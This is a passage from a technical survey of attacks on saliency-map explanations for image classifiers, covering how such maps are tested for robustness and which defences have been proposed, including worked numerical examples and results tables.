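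Vitrack Tamam and colleagues' algorithm, AttaXAI, has the same two goals as Dombrowski and colleagues' attack: match a target map and preserve the output. In each round, it adds different random changes to the current image, submits the results to the network, and moves the image in the direction of the changes that worked best. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues used three network designs and five saliency methods. They ran 100 pairs of images for each combination of network, dataset and method, and allowed 50,000 queries per image. All the altered images kept their labels.

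It is less clear how closely the maps matched their targets. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error fell from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ after 10,000 queries to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$ after 50,000. The square root of the latter gives a typical error of $2.8 \times 10^{-5}$. If the maps add up to 1, as Dombrowski and colleagues' do, that is larger than the average score in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which is about $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$. The published examples look like their targets, but Vitrack Tamam and colleagues note that a smaller error didn't always make an attack more convincing. Their measure of how much the altered image differed from the original also more than tripled between 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

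The plain gradient was the easiest method to attack. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG-16 and MobileNet but among the easiest on Inception, so a user can't rely on it to be robust on every network.

Fifty thousand queries could also attract attention. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoid the long search by copying pixels from another photograph. Their attack works as follows:

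1. Classify the original image and note the runner-up class. For a picture of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. Take the photograph that the network most confidently labels "cat", compute its saliency map, and select a share of the pixels with the highest positive scores.
3. Blend those pixels into the original image, at the same positions, with a small weight $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.06, a pixel of 0.50 in the dog picture and 0.90 in the cat picture becomes $0.94 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.90 = 0.524$.

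The attacker still has to query the network to choose the cat picture, but creates the altered image in a single step. Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from 500 ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16. They measured the change in each map by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new maps and dividing by the total of the old map. On this scale, 0% means no change, and two maps with equal totals that don't overlap differ by 200%. The table shows the results for $\alpha = 0.06$, with Gaussian noise for comparison. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs.

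| Saliency method and share of pixels selected | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, 1% | 34.0% | 30.3% | 37.2% | 16.6% |
| Plain gradient, 10% | 61.3% | 52.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 1% | 17.8% | 21.8% | 45.4% | 21.6% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP, 10% | 52.8% | 49.9% | 109.3% | 56.3% |

On the transformer, the attack changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On the ResNet-18, it changed them only slightly more than noise did, and with 1% of the pixels and DeepLIFT SHAP it changed them less. Pesce and colleagues claim that their method significantly outperforms the baseline, which is true of the transformer but too strong for the ResNet-18. The comparison also favours the attack, because the noise left the images more similar to the originals.

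The attack is also weaker than the earlier ones because it doesn't steer the map towards a chosen target and has no step to keep the label the same. In the results above, the network's confidence in its original prediction changed by less than 3 percentage points on average. The most useful finding here may be that random noise, which requires no skill and could come from a camera or from compression, altered the ResNet-18's maps by 20% to 50%. As with top-k overlap, this doesn't mean that a viewer would see the map highlight a different object.

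These attackers change only the image, but someone who controls the network can also alter the network to produce misleading maps, as *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes.

### Are transformers more vulnerable?

Based on the table, a vision transformer's maps seem easier to change than a convolutional network's. Pesce and colleagues point out that the transformer's predictions changed less than the ResNet-18's, so the transformer's robustness to noise doesn't seem to carry over to its explanations.

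Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found the opposite. They treated each map as one long list of numbers, scaled it to length 1, and searched for the small change to the image that moved this list furthest. If $\theta$ is the angle between the old and new maps, the distance is

$$2 \sin(\theta / 2)$$

which is 0 if the maps are proportional and 2 if they are exact opposites. For networks trained without any special protection on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average was 0.61 for a ResNet-50 and 0.11 for a ViT-B/16. These correspond to angles of about 36 and 6 degrees.

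The changes behind these figures were very small. Mehrpanah and colleagues scaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1 and limited the length of the change to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by less than 0.3% of a standard deviation.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show which kind of network is more vulnerable. Pesce and colleagues used networks already trained on ImageNet, blended in pixels from other photographs, and added up differences in scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on a much smaller dataset, used the gradient to search for the worst change, and measured angles. They also replaced the transformer's usual smooth activation function with ReLU, and the transformer reached only 67% accuracy, compared with 77% for the ResNet-50. Their search took only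 ten steps, so a longer one might have found larger changes for either network.

They also computed their maps from the logarithm of the class's probability instead of its logit. This avoids zero second derivatives, because the softmax that produces the probability is curved even when the rest of the network is made of ReLU units. An attacker can then find a search direction without replacing ReLU with softplus.

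Unlike the 2017 and 2019 experiments, this experiment included Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown only that Grad-CAM withstands noise designed to change the prediction. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that the robustness of different attribution methods is highly correlated, so a network with unstable gradient maps probably has less stable Grad-CAM maps too. The correlation doesn't show how much Grad-CAM's maps changed, and a coarse map may change less than a detailed one.

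Another common kind of map shows a transformer's attention weights as a heatmap. A transformer divides an image into patches, and each layer combines information from different patches using attention weights that add up to 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of such a map depends on how unevenly a layer can spread its attention, not on curvature.

With two patches, for example, an attack that reverses weights of 0.99 and 0.01 changes the map by a distance of 1.39. If the layer can't make the weights more uneven than 0.6 and 0.4, reversing them changes the map by only 0.28. The formal version measures how even the weights are by their entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equal. An attacker can change the weights less when the layer's minimum possible entropy is higher. But a layer that always spreads its attention almost evenly produces a map of nearly uniform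 brightness, so the added stability makes the map less informative.

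## Whether an unstable map is a wrong map

Because an attribution attack can change a saliency map without changing the prediction, many people conclude that the maps can't be trusted. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. The original image and the altered one look the same.
2. The network gives both the same prediction.
3. The network's reasons should therefore be the same for both.
4. The two maps differ.
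5. At least one of the maps is therefore wrong.

The attack experiments support the first two premises. The fourth depends partly on how we measure the difference between two maps. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because a network can reach the same output in more than one way. The ship classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied relied on the sails in some photographs and the wheelhouse in others, and nobody would call the map for either kind of photograph wrong just because the maps differ. An attack is surprising only because the original and altered photographs look identical to a person.

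### Both gradients can be correct

Ghorbani and colleagues, who introduced these attacks, say their results show that the maps are vulnerable, but not that the methods are broken. A gradient map gives the network's sensitivity to infinitesimal changes at one input. The attack replaces that input with another, and the new map correctly gives the sensitivity there. On this view, the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

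The earlier example with the logit $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and the images (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) supports them. In each image, a tiny change to the darker pixel doesn't change the logit, so that pixel's score of 0 is correct. If "reasons" means local sensitivities, the reasons did change between the two images, and the third premise is false.

However, a user might want to know why the logit is 1 and not 0. For both images, the answer is that both pixels are bright and either one would nearly suffice. Blackening one leaves the logit at 0.99 or more, while blackening both lowers it to 0. The third premise therefore holds for this question. Both gradient maps are misleading here, because each gives no credit to a pixel that could have produced almost the whole logit alone.

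A different method, such as SHAP, can give a stable answer. Starting from a black image, the first pixel of the first image adds 1.00 to the output if it is revealed first and 0.01 if it is revealed second. The second pixel adds 0.99 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.505, 0.495) for the first image and (0.495, 0.505) for the altered one. The fragility therefore depends partly on what the map measures, and not only on the network, though this example doesn't show that SHAP values are stable for deep networks.

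### What an attack damages

People use saliency maps in two ways, and an attack affects them differently.

Some researchers want a saliency map to describe the network's local sensitivity, for example to find which tiny changes would raise a score. An attack doesn't harm this use, because the map of the altered image is correct for that image. A large difference between the maps of the original and altered images also shows how sharply the network's gradient changes.

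Most users want to know why the network recognised an object. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who sees a highlighted section in one pathology image and then looks for similar features in other patients. She assumes that the map would be much the same for any similar image, and the attack shows that it wouldn't. This also undermines the map of the original, unaltered image, because a highlight that an invisible change could have moved is not good evidence about other patients.

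The clinician draws a wrong conclusion from correct scores. Sarpong and Commey make the related argument that when two methods disagree about an image, asking which one is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms the user prefers. That is a fair defence of the methods, but it is little help to a clinician who has only the heatmap.

### A shift that the network cancels

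A test can rule out the network as the cause when a map changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant to every image and adjusted the network to cancel it out. If a neuron in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ and every input shifts by $m$, replacing $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before.

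Suppose a picture has one white pixel and one black pixel, and the logit is $S = 2x_1 + x_2$. Software may store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Switching from the first encoding to the second subtracts 1 from each pixel, so the model needs a bias of 3 to keep the logit the same.

| | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
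| Model | $2x_1 + x_2$ | $2x_1 + x_2 + 3$ |
| Logit | 2 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The picture, the weights and the logit are the same, but gradient times input attributes the logit to the black pixel instead of the white one.

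Kindermans and colleagues did this with a network that recognised handwritten MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings. Gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps. SmoothGrad, which averages maps from another method, gave identical maps only when that method did.

A black baseline protects integrated gradients only if the shift is the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied across the image, which they calculated from a drawing of a cat. Gradient times input gives the drawing $\hat s$ as its map if

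$$m = \frac{\hat s}{\nabla S(x)} - x$$

because multiplying the gradient by $x + m$ then gives $\hat s$. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. A cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline, as the apparent explanation of a digit. Only PatternAttribution, which chooses its reference point from the covariance of the data, was unaffected.

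The third premise is true here by construction, so the difference between the maps can't reflect a difference in the network's reasons. But the methods have a partial defence. Gradient times input compares each pixel with the value 0, which means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps make different comparisons. If the user shifts the baseline along with the images, integrated gradients gives the same map for any constant shift, including the cat. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would have solved the problem for many of the methods, though they warn that other transformations would need other fixes.

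The practical danger is that a user changes the reference without noticing. Sarpong and Commey report that many gradient implementations use an all-zero baseline, and what zero means depends on how the software prepares its images. Kindermans and colleagues expect a person to spot the cat but doubt that anyone would spot the equivalent in audio or text.

### Maps that barely change when the weights do

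If instability doesn't prove that a map is wrong, stability might still be a sign that it is right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found a clear counterexample. (Julius Adebayo also led the 2022 study of hospital tags, and Kim worked on this paper and on the constant-shift paper.)

They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map of the same image at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change substantially. They tested Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

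The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through each ReLU, gave nearly the same map however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map, also barely changed.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result of the randomisation test depended on whether the scores were compared with or without their signs. Suppose an image has pixels (1, 0.8, 0, 0), and the gradient is (2, −3, 1, 4) before randomisation and (−1, 2, −3, 1) afterwards.

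| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2, −2.4, 0, 0) | (−1, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| Absolute values | (2, 2.4, 0, 0) | (1, 1.6, 0, 0) |

The rank correlation is 1 when the pixels are ranked by absolute value, because the order is the same both times, and −1 when they are ranked by signed value, because the order reverses. Black pixels score zero whatever the gradient is, so the outline of the object remains visible even when the gradient is random. In the ImageNet experiment, the signed correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several more stages of randomization.

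In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of changing the weights. They trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled data, though the networks could only guess the labels of new images. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten zero still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit's shape also remained clear with integrated gradients and gradient times input. An analyst could easily believe from such maps that the network had learned to recognise digits.

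Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. They also explain why an untrained network can produce a similar map. In a single convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLU units are on. In a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge, the pattern changes, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filter is random.

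An edge detector reveals nothing about the network, but it would probably do well on a test of attribution robustness because an invisible change to a photograph hardly moves its edges.

### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these results came partly from the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If an untrained network also responds to the digit, the maps for the trained and untrained networks should both highlight it, so their similarity isn't evidence against the method.

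They therefore designed tasks for which a trained and an untrained network should have different maps. In one, they removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the missing half. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The guided backpropagation maps differed from those of an untrained network, and in the example with the espresso and the baboon, they highlighted the espresso.

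These results rest on example images, without similarity scores, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights, contrary to what Adebayo and colleagues claimed. The original warning still applies to photographs of a single object in the middle of the frame, which many users work with. The map for such a photograph may well be correct, but it doesn't help the user distinguish a trained network from a random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model. They worry that the test may be too easy to pass, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass their version of it.

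A second group of critics started from a conflict between two tests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues computed maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But in the randomisation test, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods.

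One reason they give is that the randomisation test rewards noise. It often measures structural similarity, which includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated random noise, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and a constant of 0.001, the factor is about 0.01, close to the best possible result. A method that drew random dots would therefore pass with distinction. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may explain part of their success.

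The other reason is that the randomised network isn't entirely new. If the lower layers are intact and don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, a result proved by Binder and colleagues implies that, with random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

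Several of these critics had helped to develop LRP, which does badly in the randomisation test. They also admit that blurring patches produces unnatural images. Their argument about noise doesn't depend on either point. They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing the weights should change the explanation, but recommend using the test only to check whether the explanation changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also mention an objection by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs.

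Other researchers have repeated the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that don't modify gradients during backpropagation were sensitive to the weights. This agrees with the original result, since guided backpropagation does modify gradients.

The weight randomisation test remains common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it and the constant shift as tests of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings and calls it a complementary diagnostic, but still uses it to compare versions of its own method. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. Maps of unrelated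 noise would score nearly 1, the maximum, so the problem Binder and colleagues identified applies here too.

### Counting inputs as similar only if the network does

The dispute over the third premise also affects how researchers measure robustness. If maps change because the network is fragile, a test based on small input changes measures the network as well as the saliency method. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the two by changing the definition of similar inputs. In their definition, $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if

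$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \tilde x - x \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class. It isn't enough for the two images to look alike or even to have the same label, because the logits must be close too. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of similar images:

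$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert_2\big]$$

Here $g$ is the saliency map, and a lower value means a more robust method.

Adding random noise is an unreliable way to find the similar images because it often changes the network's classification. On one image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies when the noise was up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% when it was up to 0.06. Kiourti and colleagues instead train a separate generative adversarial network for each photograph, in which one network produces images and another classifies them as real or generated. They use about 1,500 copies of the photograph as the real images and add penalties that control the class and the logit. This takes about 46 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

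They then trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three datasets, with accuracies of 99.1% and 69% on MNIST, 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, and 94.5% and 76.5% on the X-rays. They reasoned that a measure of saliency methods should rank them in the same order for both classifiers. An older measure, sensitivity, is the largest distance between an image's map and the maps of nearby training images with the same predicted class. It ranked integrated gradients last for the good CIFAR-10 classifier and fourth for the bad one. OSR gave the same order for both classifiers on every dataset.

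This consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OSR measures what users care about. By the formula, dividing all of a method's scores by 100 would also divide its OSR by 100 without changing how the map looks, so some of the consistency might come from some methods producing larger scores than others. A map that never changes would also get a perfect OSR of 0.

The new definition of similarity is also loose. In the published examples, $\delta$ is 5, and if a class's logit falls by 5 while the other logits stay the same, a probability of 99% drops to about 40%. A network that is so much less certain may well have different reasons. Even with a $\delta$ of zero, the third premise could fail. The two images in the example with the maximum have the same logit, so OSR counts them as similar and penalises the gradient for changing, although the gradient is correct for both.

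OSR is an average, so it also can't rule out attacks. A method could produce stable maps for almost all similar images and still fail on one that an attacker finds.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the model's output matched the sum of those pixels' scores. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input had low robustness and higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Results from a few methods on three datasets can't settle this, but they are another reason not to choose a map for its stability alone. This also applies to maps with a mathematical guarantee of stability, because they can locate objects poorly.

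### How the metric changes the verdict

The fourth premise, that the maps differ, needs a measure of difference. Common measures can give conflicting results even on a row of eight pixels. The table compares three altered maps with the original for such a row, where the object covers the first four pixels.

| Map | Scores | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Shift of the centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
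| Original | 22, 21, 20, 19, 6, 5, 4, 3 | | | |
| Object's scores reshuffled | 20, 19, 22, 21, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.08 pixels |
| Background's scores reshuffled | 22, 21, 20, 19, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.10 pixels |
| Half the highlight moved away | 22, 21, 3, 4, 5, 6, 19, 20 | 100% | 0.17 | 1.31 pixels |

Top-2 overlap is as low as possible for the first alteration, which a viewer would hardly notice, and perfect for the third, which moves half of the highlight to the other end of the row. Rank correlation falls for the third alteration, but it also falls when only the background changes. When the object in a photograph is small, rank correlation can depend mostly on the order of thousands of almost irrelevant pixels.

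The shift of the centre of mass gives the most sensible results here, but it can also miss changes. A highlight in the middle of the image could split into two halves at opposite edges without moving the centre of mass.

In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients was the most robust of the three main methods by all three measures. The choice of measure did affect how unstable the maps looked under random noise, which greatly reduced the top-k overlap but left the maps' overall shape much the same.

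The right metric depends on how someone will use the map. For a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy, the highlight's shift in millimetres would be more informative than any correlation. An analyst reporting the ten most important pixels needs top-k overlap. Signs matter too. Ghorbani and colleagues took absolute values before comparing maps, so their measures would not detect an attack that turned evidence for a tumour into evidence against it without changing the size of any score.

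## Defences against manipulated maps

Attribution attacks succeed because a network's gradient can change abruptly between two nearly identical images. Some defences smooth the explanation, and others train the network so that its gradient changes more gradually. Neither approach usually guarantees that the map for a particular image is robust, so researchers have developed methods for proving which parts of a map will persist under any sufficiently small change to the image.

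### Smoothing the explanation

In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the corners of the ReLU units, where the gradient jumps. While computing the map, they replace each ReLU with softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how sharply the function bends. With a large $\beta$ it is almost the same as ReLU, and with a small $\beta$ it curves gently. The network still uses ReLU for its predictions, so its accuracy doesn't change. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that their upper limit on the change in a gradient map is proportional to $\beta$, and found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well in practice.

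The earlier example with the logit $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows the effect. This logit equals $x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, which contains one ReLU unit. The table gives the gradient for the original picture, the attacked picture, and a third picture with one white and one black pixel.

| | (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.731, 0.269) | (0.269, 0.731) | (1.000, 0.000) |
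| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | (1.000, 0.000) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | (0.731, 0.269) |

With a $\beta$ of 10, the attack hardly changes the map. Each pixel gets about half the credit, which is close to its SHAP value. A $\beta$ of 1 makes the map even steadier but less faithful to the original network. In the third picture, the black pixel gets 27% of the credit, although a small change to it has no effect on the real logit.

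SmoothGrad has a similar effect because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. If the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first pixel of (1.00, 0.99) is still larger in about 53% of the copies, so the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47). For a network with one layer, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the softplus gradient equals the average SmoothGrad would reach with infinitely many copies, provided the noise follows a particular, nearly normal distribution. They found that the two methods produce similar-looking maps in deeper networks. Softplus needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

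Lowering the softplus parameter $\beta$, which smooths the maps, brought the manipulated maps back towards the originals for all six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues had attacked. Those attacks targeted the unsmoothed maps, but an attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map instead. When they tested this, both softplus and SmoothGrad were still substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods.

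The main drawback is that a smoothed map describes a different network from the one that makes the predictions. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy on the ten classes of Imagenette fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. They then searched for small changes that alter the map and found almost none, so the maps were very stable, but they explained a network that could no longer classify the images. A larger $\beta$ would keep the smoothed network closer to the original but give less protection.

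### Training against changes in the map

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to keep its prediction when an attacker alters the image, but this may not protect the saliency map. In the example with the maximum, the attack doesn't change the logit, so training has no error to correct.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the saliency maps of networks that recognise MNIST digits and measured what share of the top quarter of pixels stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 57.3% for an ordinary network and 58.5% for one with adversarial training. It rose above 80% for a network trained against attacks on the map itself.

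IG-NORM, a form of attribution regularisation from 2019, builds this aim into the training objective. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, describe it as a penalty on the difference between the integrated-gradients maps of an image and its altered version:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x) - \mathrm{IG}(x + \delta) \rVert$$

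In the example with the maximum, the two maps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is large even though the logit hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues compared IG-NORM with ordinary training on eight datasets of photographs. Models trained with IG-NORM ranged from 1.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images to 2.4 points more accurate, so any loss of accuracy was small. The comparison measured how well the predictions withstood attacks, but not how much the maps changed. The predictions became more robust on two datasets and slightly less robust on the other six.

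### Penalising curvature

Computing the map of an attacked image at every training step is expensive. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the cause of the instability instead, which is the size of the second derivatives. If $H$ is the Hessian, let $\lVert H \rVert_F$ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this never exceeds $H^*$, then for a gradient map $h$ and a change $\delta$,

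$$\lVert h(x) - h(x + \delta) \rVert \le H^* \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Unlike their 2019 bound, this one doesn't require the output to stay exactly the same. For the earlier logit $x_1 + x_2 + 25(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the Hessian's entries are 50 and −50, so its size is $\sqrt{4 \times 50^2} = 100$. The attack's change to the input, (0.01, −0.01), has length 0.0141, so the bound limits the gradient's change to 1.41. The gradient moves from (1, 1) to (2, 0), a distance of 1.41, which is the most the bound allows.

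The new training objective adds the squared size of the Hessian for every training image:

$$\text{classification loss} + \zeta \sum_x \lVert H(x) \rVert_F^2$$

Computing the full Hessian $H$ would take one backward pass per pixel. But if $v$ is a vector of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\lVert Hv \rVert^2$ is $\lVert H \rVert_F^2$, and computing $Hv$ takes only one extra backward pass. The paper uses normally distributed numbers, but the arithmetic is simpler if each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1. In the example, $\lVert Hv \rVert^2$ is then 0 for $v = (1, 1)$ and 20,000 for $v = (1, -1)$. Reversing both signs of $v$ gives the same values, so the average is 10,000, or $100^2$.

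Dombrowski and colleagues combined this penalty with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and softplus. They now used softplus during training as well, so the map and the predictions came from the same network. They tested the combination by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The table shows the average correlation between the maps before and after adding noise.

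| Saliency method | Original network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method improved, and the least stable ones improved most. Moderate weight decay also raised accuracy, and the best networks classified 88% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell with very strong weight decay, a heavy curvature penalty, or a $\beta$ below 5.

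These figures measure stability under random noise, which changes maps much less than a deliberate attack does. The bound covers attacks too, but the experiment doesn't show how well the trained network withstands one. The ranking of the methods also needs care, because guided backpropagation is among the most stable here but gave nearly the same maps for randomised networks.

### Adversarial training with smoothed activations

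*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* returns to ordinary adversarial training and adds a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each grid of activations $A$ with a Gaussian filter $G_\sigma$, mixes the blurred grids using learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The blur is meant to suppress abrupt local changes in the activations, which could make the gradient jump. In the paper's tests with random noise, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the block improved them further. The paper also measures relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits (lower is better). The table shows this measure for plain gradient maps, along with each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

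| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With smoothing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

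Adversarial training made output stability worse on all three datasets. The smoothing block recovered some of the loss, though very little on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network's output was still the most stable. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the two sets of small images and 30 on Imagenette.

The graduate students in the paper's user study nevertheless preferred the new maps. On average, they rated their trust in the classification at 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the one with the smoothing block, even though the latter makes more mistakes. They judged individual images rather than overall accuracy, but a user who has only the map could also place more trust in the less accurate network.

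### Telling the network where to look

Chen and colleagues' own method, explanation-guided adversarial training, tries to make a map both steady and sensible. It adds three terms to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ penalises changes in the prediction and in the Grad-CAM map when an attacker alters the image. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the map and a mask of the regions the network should use. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ adds blends of two images from the same class to training, to cover a wider range of inputs, and favours concise maps.

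Chen and colleagues argue that the mask is necessary because a perfectly stable map can still highlight a misleading region. But people would have to draw accurate masks by hand, so the method uses a greyscale copy of the image as the mask instead. This rewards the network for attending to bright areas even when they are background, such as the snow around a black dog.

The method made predictions much more robust. On the Caltech101 photographs, accuracy under attack was 98.23%, compared with 38.51% for ordinary training. Across the eight datasets, accuracy on unaltered images ranged from 1.1 percentage points lower to 2.6 points higher. Chen and colleagues report that training time increased by only 16%.

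The evidence about the maps is mixed. On seven of the eight datasets, removing the highlighted region lowered the network's confidence more than it did with ordinary training, which suggests that these regions mattered to the network. But keeping only the highlighted region also lowered confidence more on seven of the eight, so the regions usually left out more of what the network needed. The attacks used in training target the prediction rather than the map. The main comparison doesn't include attacks on the map, so it doesn't show how well the maps would withstand them.

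### Steadier maps from a larger learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that ordinary training can produce steady maps without an extra term in the objective. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and a large rate prevents the weights from settling in a sharply curved minimum of the error.

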